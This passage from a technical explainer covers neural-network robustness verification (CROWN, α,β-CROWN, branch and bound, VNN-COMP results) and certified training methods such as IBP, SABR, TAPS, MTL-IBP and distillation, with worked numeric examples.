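The procedure needs the bounds l and u for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter compute them by the same method, one layer at a time. The first layer's bounds follow exactly from the ball. For each unit in the second layer, they run two backward passes with that unit in place of the margin, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. They then use the results to bound the third layer, and so on. The computation grows with the square of the number of layers, so this method is slower than IBP, but its bounds can be far tighter. Wong and Kolter report that cruder bounds, which limit how much each layer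 can stretch a perturbation, were typically worse by many orders of magnitude.

CROWN, which Huan Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a closely related method. It bounds each activation function with one straight line above and one below, then substitutes these lines backwards through the network. For ReLU networks, the upper line is that of the triangle and the lower line is αz. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026), this back-substitution gives the same bound as a linear-program solver would for the same two lines, under mild conditions. However, the triangle has two lower edges and CROWN keeps only one line below the ReLU, so its bound depends on the slope α.

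### Choosing the slopes

Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one and the backward pass entirely linear. Another common rule minimizes the area between the two lines. For a ReLU, the resulting slope is 1 if u > |l| and 0 if u < |l|. Both rules set each unit's slope separately, and Kern and colleagues note that the best choice for each unit may not give the best bound on the output.

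The margin in the example does not show this, because both of its coefficients are negative and only the upper lines matter. Suppose the network has a second rival class, whose logit difference is 0.5 + h₁ + h₂ − x₁. (The network can pass x₁ through a third unit that is always on.) Its true minimum is 0.5, at the origin. With slope α for both units, the lower bound is

0.5 + (2α − 1)x₁ ≥ 0.5 − |2α − 1|

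A slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.5, which proves nothing, while a slope of ½ gives the exact answer. The area rule doesn't help in choosing the slope here, because every slope leaves the same area when l = −2 and u = 2.

α-CROWN, an improved version of CROWN, treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and raises the bound by gradient ascent. At α = 0.2, the bound above is −0.1 and rises by 2 for each unit increase in α, so gradient ascent moves α towards ½. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent at any time. Wong and Kolter's rule also gives ½ here, but no fixed rule always gives the best slope. For a logit difference of 2.5 + 2h₁ − h₂, a slope of ½ gives a bound of −0.5, while a slope of 0 gives the true minimum of 0.5.

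If the bounds on the hidden units stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the full linear program with the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because it also optimises the slopes used to bound the hidden units.

Other activation functions need lines of their own. GELU, a smooth function used in many vision transformers, is one example. Kern and colleagues fix the slope m of the upper line first and then shift the line up until it clears the function f, using the offset

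b(m) = max over z between l and u of f(z) − mz

For the ReLU between −2 and 2, the offset b(m) is the larger of 2m and 2 − 2m for slopes between 0 and 1. Its minimum is 1, at m = ½, which gives the upper line of the triangle. Every slope has a valid offset, so gradient ascent works as before. When there is no formula for the maximum, the method encloses the function once between chains of line segments and uses those instead. In the reported experiments, it proved up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

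### Branch and bound

Even with the best slopes, a relaxation's lower bound can fall below the true minimum. If the margin in the example is changed to 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, its true minimum is 0.5, so the network is still robust. But intervals give a lower bound of −1.5 and the triangle relaxation gives −0.5, so neither proves this.

The remedy is to bring back a few of the on/off patterns. The verifier picks an unstable unit and divides the ball into the part where the unit's input is negative and the part where it is positive. In each part the unit is stable and needs no relaxation. This is how the search goes for the example, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂:

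| Part of the ball | Lower bound on the margin as a function of the inputs | Its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

After the first split, the relaxation proves that the answer doesn't change in the part where z₁ ≤ 0, and only the other part needs a second split. The three proven parts cover the whole ball, so the proof is complete.

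This method is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled parts, drops any part whose bound is positive, and splits the rest further. Once every unit is stable on a part, the network is linear there, and a linear program finds the exact minimum. If that minimum is zero or below, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Branch and bound is therefore a complete verifier, though in the worst case it still visits every pattern. It saves time when a bound settles a part early, as it did for z₁ ≤ 0, which covers two patterns.

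A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the units. In the example, cutting the range of x₂ into four strips of width 0.5 and recomputing the triangle in each gives bounds of at least 0.1, which again proves that the answer doesn't change. This works well for networks with few inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so image verifiers mostly split units.

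### α,β-CROWN

Most work on certified training now uses the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines these ideas. According to its developers, whose description Ladner and colleagues reproduce, it starts from CROWN bounds with optimised slopes and adds branch and bound when these are not enough. Back-substitution consists of matrix operations, so a graphics processor can bound many parts of the ball at once. A conventional linear-program solver is much harder to speed up in this way.

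The β refers to how the verifier uses the splits. After a split on z₁ ≤ 0, the unit is stable, but back-substitution still minimizes over the whole ball, including points where z₁ is positive. Suppose the lower bound in this part is 1 − x₁ − x₂. Its minimum over the ball is −1, at (1, 1), which lies outside the part because z₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 2 there. Inside the part, x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so adding β(x₁ + x₂) with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the inputs cancel and the minimum over the ball rises from −1 to 1. The verifier optimizes β and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

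Another addition is cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. In the example, the cut h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 would prove the version with 2.5 without any splitting. The triangle cannot supply this cut because it bounds each unit separately. One of the verifier's methods derives cuts from parts of the search it has already settled. For instance, once it has proved the case in which two units are both on, any counterexample must have at least one of them off, and the method can use this constraint elsewhere in the search.

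For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can instead use a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable unit gets a variable that is 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on, and tight bounds from α-CROWN speed up the search. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a further step, Clip-and-Verify, which discards regions that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on hidden units in the remaining regions. Its developers report that it cut the running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

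### What size of network can it handle?

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, runs every program on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample scores 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores nothing. α,β-CROWN came first in 2025 and again in 2026, when 13 programs took part. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with one answer counted as wrong. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

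The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on some of the networks. ResNets are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
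| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| One ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Six CNN7 networks, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | not reported | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The first row covers the networks on which *Reluplex* demonstrated its method in 2017, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Verification then took from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

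None of these rows gives a certified accuracy, because whoever proposed each set of problems chose what to include. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the ResNet and transformer tests. It picked pictures at random but excluded those that plain CROWN or a similar method could easily prove and, for the transformers, those on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. The CNN7 set deliberately includes hard problems, and α,β-CROWN had failed to settle 18 of its 60 problems in 1,000 seconds. Entrants may also tune their programs to each set of problems, so the winning team's results on its own tests probably overstate its program's performance somewhat.

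Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is hard to assess because the test set has no known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. On two other sets, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

The number of unstable units matters more than the number of parameters, so the result for VGG16 does not mean that α,β-CROWN can certify any network with 138 million parameters. The VGG16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and a change to one pixel leaves most units stable. A test generator called ReluSplitter makes verification harder by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. If z always lies between 1 and 3, for example, replacing it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) turns one stable unit into two unstable ones. α,β-CROWN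 settled all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter set, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs PGD and then α-CROWN but never splits, settled 52.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN also gives a rough idea of how much splitting helps on other networks. SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved on a set of malware classifiers, 54 of 139 on the aircraft networks, and none on the ResNets and CNN7 networks. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the ResNet tests leave out the images that plain CROWN can verify.

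Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to be verifiable. The six CNN7 networks come from a recent certified training method, and its developers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, after spending about 35 days of computing on them. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it ran out of time on 6.58% of pictures for a standard CNN7 and 14.33% for a wider version. The wider network has lower certified accuracy, 60.28% against 66.04%, but it may be more robust, because its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61% if the undecided pictures are counted.

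How a network was trained seems to matter at least as much as its size. The ResNets in the table were trained using CROWN bounds, and α,β-CROWN settled most of their hard cases within 100 seconds each. By contrast, Mao and colleagues put the certified accuracy of their adversarially trained CNN7 at roughly zero.

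## How is a network trained so that the proof succeeds?

A verifier can prove very little about a network trained only to withstand attacks. In June 2026, Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on five adversarially trained networks, one for each usual ℓ∞ radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and one for 1/255 on TinyImageNet. All five were CNN7s, the seven-layer convolutional networks used to compare most certified training methods. One was the CIFAR-10 network mentioned at the start, with 72.41% accuracy under attack and a certified accuracy of about zero. The other four had no higher certified accuracy. Even for the MNIST network at radius 0.1, which had 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten inputs within 1,000 seconds each. Ten inputs are too few to show that certified accuracy is exactly zero, but the same result on all five networks leaves little doubt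 that it is very low.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows how a network can be robust and still hard to verify. Let w be the size of the second input's weight, which was 1 in the earlier version:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂)
margin = 3.5 − h₁ − h₂

As before, both inputs lie between −1 and 1. For any w from 0 to 1, h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, so the lowest margin in the ball is 1.5. The margin at the centre is always 3.5. Changing w therefore does not reduce the adversarial training loss. But the lower bound from interval arithmetic is 1.5 − 2w, which is 1.5 when w = 0 and −0.5 when w = 1. A large network can have many weights like this one, which loosen the bounds without making attacks easier.

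### The certified loss

Certified training includes the bounds in the training objective. For each rival class j, the trainer computes a lower bound lⱼ on the logit difference dⱼ over the whole ball, then puts these bounds into the cross-entropy formula in place of the differences:

certified loss = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−lⱼ))

This loss is the upper bound on the worst-case loss described at the start. The bounds depend on the weights through sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so backpropagation can compute the gradient as it does for the ordinary loss.

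For the two-unit network with interval bounds, the losses are:

| w | True worst-case loss | Lower bound on the margin | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.201 | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 0 | 0.201 | 1.5 | 0.201 |

At w = 1, the gradient of the certified loss with respect to w is about 1.245, so one step with a learning rate of 0.4 lowers w to about 0.5. The interval bounds now prove that the network is robust, although its true worst-case loss has not changed.

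Reducing w can lower accuracy on other classes. When both units are on, h₁ − h₂ equals 2w·x₂, so a smaller w weakens the signal about x₂ that reaches the next layer. At w = 0 the network's output doesn't depend on x₂, which lowers accuracy if x₂ helps to distinguish some other pair of classes.

### The first certified networks

Early certified training used fairly elaborate bounds. Gowal and colleagues describe a method by Raghunathan and colleagues based on a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces exact constraints on the network's values with the weaker condition that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The resulting bound is a penalty that adapts to the network during training. Wong and Kolter instead trained on the bound from their backward pass through the dual network. They trained a convolutional MNIST classifier and proved that no attack at ε = 0.1 could raise its error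 above 5.8%.

The main obstacle was the amount of computation these bounds required. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training set for a small network on a single graphics processor. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds and seven-step PGD training took 8.5 seconds. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes, even with random projections, which save time by estimating some of the sums. Gowal and colleagues could not get this method to work on their largest network, which has 230,000 hidden units.

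### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation took only 3.5 seconds in the same test, but its bounds are often far too loose on an ordinary network. Others had already tried it for training, and Gowal and colleagues found that a straightforward version was unstable. They made it work with this loss and a gradual schedule:

L = κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to ½, so training begins with ordinary classification. The radius ε starts at 0 and rises slowly to its final value. At ε = 0 the ball is a single point, so the bounds are exact and the certified loss equals the clean loss. In the two-unit network with w = 1, the interval bound for radius ε is 3.5 − 4ε, which stays positive until ε reaches 0.875. Increasing ε slowly gives the weights time to adjust before the bounds become useless. Gowal and colleagues tested each part of their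 recipe and found that the schedule for ε was necessary.

The final training radius can be larger than the test radius. For example, their best MNIST network at a test radius of ε = 0.1 was trained with a final radius of 0.2.

With this schedule, the networks adapted so that interval bounds were nearly tight. Gowal and colleagues compared the upper bounds on error from intervals alone with those from a mixed-integer solver, which had ten minutes per picture:

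| Test set and radius | Error bound from intervals | Error bound from the solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

These networks set records for certified accuracy in most settings, but they misclassified many clean images. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, ordinary training gave a clean error of 48.84%, while training on interval bounds with a perturbation size of 1/255 raised it to 84.04%.

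The third row of the table suggests one way to lose less accuracy. At 2/255 the solver proved the network robust on almost 6% more of the pictures than intervals did. If a strong verifier does the final check, training does not have to make the intervals tight everywhere, so the network can keep some of the weights that loosen them.

### CROWN-IBP and better starting weights

Later work first tried to make training on bounds more stable. CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses intervals to bound the hidden units and then makes a single CROWN backward pass to bound the logit differences. This avoids the separate backward passes for every hidden layer that made Wong and Kolter's method slow. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, describe how the method mixes the two kinds of bound:

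bound used in training = β · CROWN-IBP bound + (1 − β) · interval bound

The trainer lowers β, the weight on the CROWN-IBP bound, from 1 to 0. In the two-unit network with w = 1, the CROWN-IBP bound is 0.5 and the interval bound is −0.5, so the training bound falls from 0.5 to −0.5 if the network's weights stay fixed. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Training ends with the interval bound, even though it is looser, because it is easier to train on.

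In 2021, Shi and colleagues addressed the rapid growth of the intervals in an untrained network. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and random starting weights. These weights are commonly given a standard deviation of √(2/1000), or about 0.045, which keeps ordinary signals at a steady size. But the absolute values of a unit's 1,000 weights then add up to about 36, so the layer makes the intervals about 36 times wider before the ReLUs cut off part of them. Shi and colleagues chose starting weights that make the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer. They also added a penalty that stabilises early training, and used batch normalisation.

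With these changes, training no longer needed the gradual shift from clean to certified loss, or the one from CROWN-IBP bounds to interval bounds, and it took much less time. The slow increase in ε remained, and most later methods still use it. Melis and colleagues, for instance, train for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with one epoch at ε = 0 and 80 in which ε rises. At 8/255 they train for 240 epochs, and ε rises for 120 of them.

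A comparison by De Palma and colleagues suggests how much the starting weights and penalty matter. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation size of 8/255 on an equal mixture of attack loss and interval loss, using the starting weights and penalty of Shi and colleagues. Interval bounds certified 34.61% of test pictures, compared with the 26.22% that Fan and Li reported in 2021 for the same mixture. The training procedures also differed in other ways, so the starting weights and penalty may explain only part of the gap.

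### SABR

The next step was to combine bounds with attacks. Gowal and colleagues describe an early method by Xiao and colleagues, from 2019, that penalised unstable ReLUs during training so that a mixed-integer solver would have fewer cases to split. In 2023, Müller and colleagues introduced SABR, which computes interval bounds only for a small box around an attacked picture. The box's size depends on a number λ between 0 and 1:

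1. Run an attack such as PGD to find a point x′ in the ball of radius ε around x.
2. Clip x′ to the smaller ball of radius (1 − λ)ε around x.
3. Compute interval bounds for the box of radius λε around the clipped point.
4. Put these bounds into the certified loss and update the weights.

The clipping keeps the box inside the original ball. SABR is ordinary adversarial training when λ = 0, because the box is then a single point, and IBP training when λ = 1, because the box is then the whole ball.

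For the two-unit network with w = 1, ε = 1 and λ = 0.1, suppose the attack finds (1, 0.4), one of the points with the lowest margin. Clipping moves it to (0.9, 0.4), so the box around it spans 0.8 to 1 in x₁ and 0.3 to 0.5 in x₂. Both units are on throughout the box, h₁ is at most 1.5, and h₂ is at most 0.7. The bound on the margin is 3.5 − 1.5 − 0.7 = 1.3, which gives a loss of 0.241. This is slightly above the true worst-case loss of 0.201 and far below the 0.974 that interval arithmetic gives for the whole ball. Small boxes also leave more units stable, so the errors of interval arithmetic tend to build up less from layer to layer.

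SABR's loss can also be too low, because the small box can miss the part of the ball where the margin is lowest. Suppose the attack starts at (−1, 0), where both units are off. The gradient there is zero, so the attack never moves. Both units are also off throughout the small box, so the bound on the margin is 3.5 and the loss is only 0.03.

### TAPS

TAPS, which Mao, Müller and colleagues also published in 2023, divides the network instead of the ball. It uses intervals for the early layers and an attack for the later ones:

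1. Propagate intervals for the whole ball through the first part of the network. This gives a box of possible values at the point where the network is split.
2. For each rival class, run PGD inside that box on the second part of the network, looking for the lowest logit difference.
3. Put the lowest differences found into the cross-entropy loss and update the weights of both parts.

The box may contain hidden values that no picture in the ball could produce, which makes the loss too high, but the attack may miss the worst point in the box, which makes the loss too low. The hope is that these errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole ball.

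TAPS requires a lot of computation because it runs a separate attack for each class. Melis and colleagues give formulas for how much computation each method needs relative to ordinary training. If there are ten classes, the attack takes one step and each part of the network accounts for half the computation, then by these formulas TAPS needs 11 times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, and SABR needs three times as much.

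### MTL-IBP and other weighted mixtures

De Palma and colleagues showed that a simpler combination works about as well. Their MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the attack loss and the interval loss for the whole ball:

```
for each batch of pictures x with labels y:
    ε  = current radius, which rises from 0 to its final value
    x' = result of an attack on x within radius ε
    A  = cross-entropy loss at x'
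    B  = certified loss from interval bounds on the whole ball
    θ  = θ - η * gradient of ((1 - α) * A + α * B) with respect to θ
```

If the attack loss is 0.6, the interval loss is 4.0 and α is 0.01, the total is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 4.0 = 0.634. The interval loss contributes only 0.04, but even this small share can change the network. In the two-unit example, the attack loss does not depend on w, so training steadily lowers w to reduce the interval loss. The formula resembles that of Gowal and colleagues, but it uses the attack loss in place of the clean loss and keeps the weight fixed during training.

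De Palma and colleagues also tried averaging other quantities. CC-IBP averages the logit differences before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. For a two-class problem with an attack loss of 0.6 and α = 0.01, the methods give these totals:

| Method | What it averages | Total if the interval loss is 4 | Total if the interval loss is 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
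| MTL-IBP | The losses | 0.634 | 40.6 |
| CC-IBP | The logit differences | 0.619 | 39.8 |
| Exp-IBP | The logarithms of the losses | 0.611 | 0.655 |

All three losses equal the attack loss at α = 0 and the interval loss at α = 1, and rise continuously in between. De Palma and colleagues call such losses expressive and prove that SABR's loss is also expressive, with λ in the role of α. They argue that this ability to move smoothly between the two extremes matters more than the exact formula, since all four methods gave similar results after careful tuning.

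The best weight α depends on the perturbation radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best balance of clean and certified accuracy with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at radius 2/255, but around 0.5 at 8/255. Branch and bound is less effective at larger radii, so training has to put more weight on keeping the network's bounds tight.

If α is too high, the network loses clean accuracy. If it is too low, the verifier has the same trouble as with adversarial training. When Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, using a similar loss, accuracy on clean and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply.

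Müller and colleagues, and later Mao and colleagues, tried to approximate the true worst-case loss as closely as possible. De Palma and colleagues tested whether this is the right goal. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different values of α, then ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference for 100 validation images. This gave a much tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss than intervals do. For perturbations of 2/255, the network with the lowest sum of clean loss and this bound came from a training loss that overestimated the bound. For 8/255, it came from one that underestimated it. The closest approximation did not give the best network in either case. The study used too few images and values of α to show which error is best in general, but it is evidence against choosing a training loss by how closely it approximates the true worst-case loss.

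### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones on both clean and attacked pictures, so two methods from 2026 distill from them. In distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs or internal signals of another, the teacher. Both methods use a teacher with the same architecture as the student and keep the teacher's weights fixed.

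AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP:

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x′) + α · interval loss

KL is the same divergence as in TRADES. The trainer attacks the student to find x′, then moves the student's output at x′ towards the teacher's output on the clean image. The teacher does not affect the interval loss, which uses only the student's bounds and the true label. The method needs only one more forward pass per batch than MTL-IBP.

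The teacher's probabilities also set a finite target for the student's margin. If the teacher gives 70% to the true class and 10% to a rival, the divergence is smallest when the student's logit difference is log(70/10), or about 1.95. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the ideal margin is infinite. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target gives a smoother objective, though they do not test this explanation separately.

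De Palma proposed CC-DIST, which compares the student's and teacher's features, the values just before the last layer, instead of their final answers. For each student feature, it mixes the value at the attacked picture with the lower and upper interval bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP. It penalises the larger of the squared distances from these two mixed bounds to the teacher's feature. Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 1.2, its bounds are 0 and 4, and α = 0.1. The mixed bounds are 1.08 and 1.48, so the penalty is (1.48 − 1)², or about 0.23. The trainer adds up these penalties and combines them with the CC-IBP loss.

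A student network needs to be trained on attacked images to learn robustness from a teacher. Melis and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, without the interval loss. A student trained to match the teacher only on clean images had 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained to match it on attacked images had 73.62%, slightly more than the teacher.

It is less clear how robust the teacher must be. De Palma reports that its robustness is essential for CC-DIST. But when Melis and colleagues gave AD-CERT a teacher trained only on clean images, certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 fell by just half a percentage point. AD-CERT may depend less on the teacher's robustness because its attacks and interval bounds already make the student robust.

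### Why the final certificate is still sound

None of the losses that combine attacks with bounds is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the MTL-IBP example, the total loss is 0.634. An upper bound below log 2, about 0.693, would prove that the network is robust at the picture. But the trainer knows only that the true worst-case loss lies between 0.6 and 4.0, so the ball may well contain a misclassified input. AD-CERT's loss is even further from an upper bound, because its first term measures agreement with the teacher and can be close to zero when the teacher is wrong.

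This does not affect the certificate, because the verifier never uses the training loss. It computes new bounds for each test picture from the finished weights. A poor training loss can produce a network that is not robust, or one that is robust but hard to verify. In either case certified accuracy will be low, but a sound verifier will not certify a picture on which the network can fail.

Melis and colleagues check each test picture, starting with the methods that need the least computation. They first discard pictures that the network misclassifies. They then discard those on which AutoAttack succeeds, but only to save time. For the rest, they try IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN in turn, and finally branch and bound with α,β-CROWN. They stop once one method finds a proof, and take at most 1,000 seconds per picture.

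These methods therefore shift much of the work from training to verification. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues needed about seven hours to train a network and three days to certify it.

Verification takes so long that it is also hard to choose α and the other settings. Melis and colleagues searched by hand, guided by quicker measurements such as the share of unstable ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test pictures, and say that this seems to be standard practice in the field. Each proof is still valid, but the reported percentages may be somewhat higher than the same networks would achieve on new pictures.

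### Preventing the collapse of one-step training

The same losses can also help when no proof is needed. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) tests whether adding interval bounds to one-step adversarial training prevents catastrophic overfitting.

The one-pixel network used earlier to explain the collapse shows why they might. Its margin is 0.12 − 4(x − 0.5) + 10 · max(0, x − 0.55), with x between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the coefficient 10 to 20 lowered the FGSM loss without making the network more robust, but it does not improve the interval bound. That bound uses the lowest value of each term separately, so the ReLU term counts as 0 and the bound is 0.12 − 0.4 = −0.28 for either coefficient. Halving the slope from 4 to 2 raises the bound to −0.08. It also raises the true lowest margin from −0.08 to 0.02, which makes the network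 robust.

De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Adding MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both ε = 8/255 and ε = 24/255. So did ForwAbs, a penalty they designed. It multiplies the width of the ball, 2ε, by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn, and penalises the total width at the output. It ignores the ReLUs and takes only one additional forward pass, while interval bounds take about two.

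Exp-IBP works better on deep networks than MTL-IBP. Before training, the interval loss of the 18-layer network was more than 10¹⁰ times that of a CNN7. With a loss that large, MTL-IBP's weighted sum either becomes huge or, if α is tiny, hardly responds to the bounds. Exp-IBP avoids this by averaging the logarithms of the losses, as the column for an interval loss of 4,000 shows on a smaller scale. In one test on SVHN, MTL-IBP caused a collapse that did not happen without it.

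They also trained CNN7 networks on a longer schedule. The one-step attack here was N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the step and often works at radii where FGSM fails. These are average accuracies under AutoAttack over five runs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
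| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| 5-step PGD | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| 10-step PGD | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

ForwAbs prevented N-FGSM from collapsing at the larger radii. At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP training, which uses no attacks, did better than ten-step PGD. But a classifier that gives the same answer for every CIFAR-10 picture is right 10% of the time under any attack, so none of these networks is much use at that radius. At 8/255, where the accuracies are more useful, IBP alone was almost 11 points behind ten-step PGD, and ForwAbs made almost no difference because N-FGSM had not collapsed. On CIFAR-100, both PGD methods did better than either method that used bounds.

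## Why do looser relaxations often train better networks?

Intervals are the loosest relaxation in common use, yet training on them usually gives higher certified accuracy than training on a tighter relaxation. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations. They measured tightness on one ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained new convolutional networks on each relaxation and certified them with the same one:

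| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the later shift to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | ran out of memory |

Over four datasets, a tighter relaxation beat intervals only once, when CROWN-IBP came out 0.7 points ahead on one network.

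The hBox result is the most puzzling. This relaxation treats linear layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs, so on any network it certifies every image that intervals certify. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the best possible network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best possible network for intervals. Yet training with hBox did not find such a network.

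Certifying each network with the relaxation used to train it does not explain why looser relaxations often train better networks. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) certified all their networks with one strong complete verifier. Training on interval bounds still did best for a small three-layer network at both usual radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But with a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, ordinary training on CROWN bounds gave 53.16% certified accuracy, compared with 45.36% for interval bounds.

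### How the bounds react to small weight changes

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the success of looser relaxations to two properties of the training loss. One is that some relaxations make the loss discontinuous, so a tiny change in the weights can change it abruptly.

Here CROWN uses the area rule, which sets the slope of its lower line to 1 if u > |l| and to 0 otherwise. If an update moves the range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the slope switches from 0 to 1 and the lowest value of the line drops from 0 to −1. The interval bound stays at 0. Wong and Kolter's line has slope u/(u − l), so its lowest value only moves from −0.497 to −0.502.

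The gradient does not show that such a jump is near. Take an output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. CROWN's lower bound is 1 when w is zero or negative, and w when it is positive. At w = −0.01 the gradient of the bound is zero, so it does not counteract an update that improves the loss on other pictures and moves w to 0.01. The bound then falls from 1 to 0.01, although the true minimum stays at 1.

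hBox jumps when a unit becomes stable, because the relaxation then switches from an interval to the exact value. If the output is the difference between two identical copies of ReLU(x + w), it is always 0. The hBox lower bound approaches −2 as w rises towards 1, then jumps to 0 once both units are always on. Jovanović and colleagues proved that interval bounds and Wong and Kolter's bounds never jump in this way.

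Wong and Kolter's relaxation still trains poorly, which "On the Paradox of Certified Training" attributes to the other property, sensitivity. If the first layer's weights shift by an amount δ along the gradient, the output bounds are ratios of two polynomials in δ. Sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can reach. For intervals it is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear in δ. In Wong and Kolter's relaxation, the slopes u/(u − l) also depend on δ, and each layer multiplies and adds such fractions, which raises the degree. With two hidden layers of 100 units, it can reach 60,000. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But sensitivity is a worst case and does not measure how rough the loss is on a real network.

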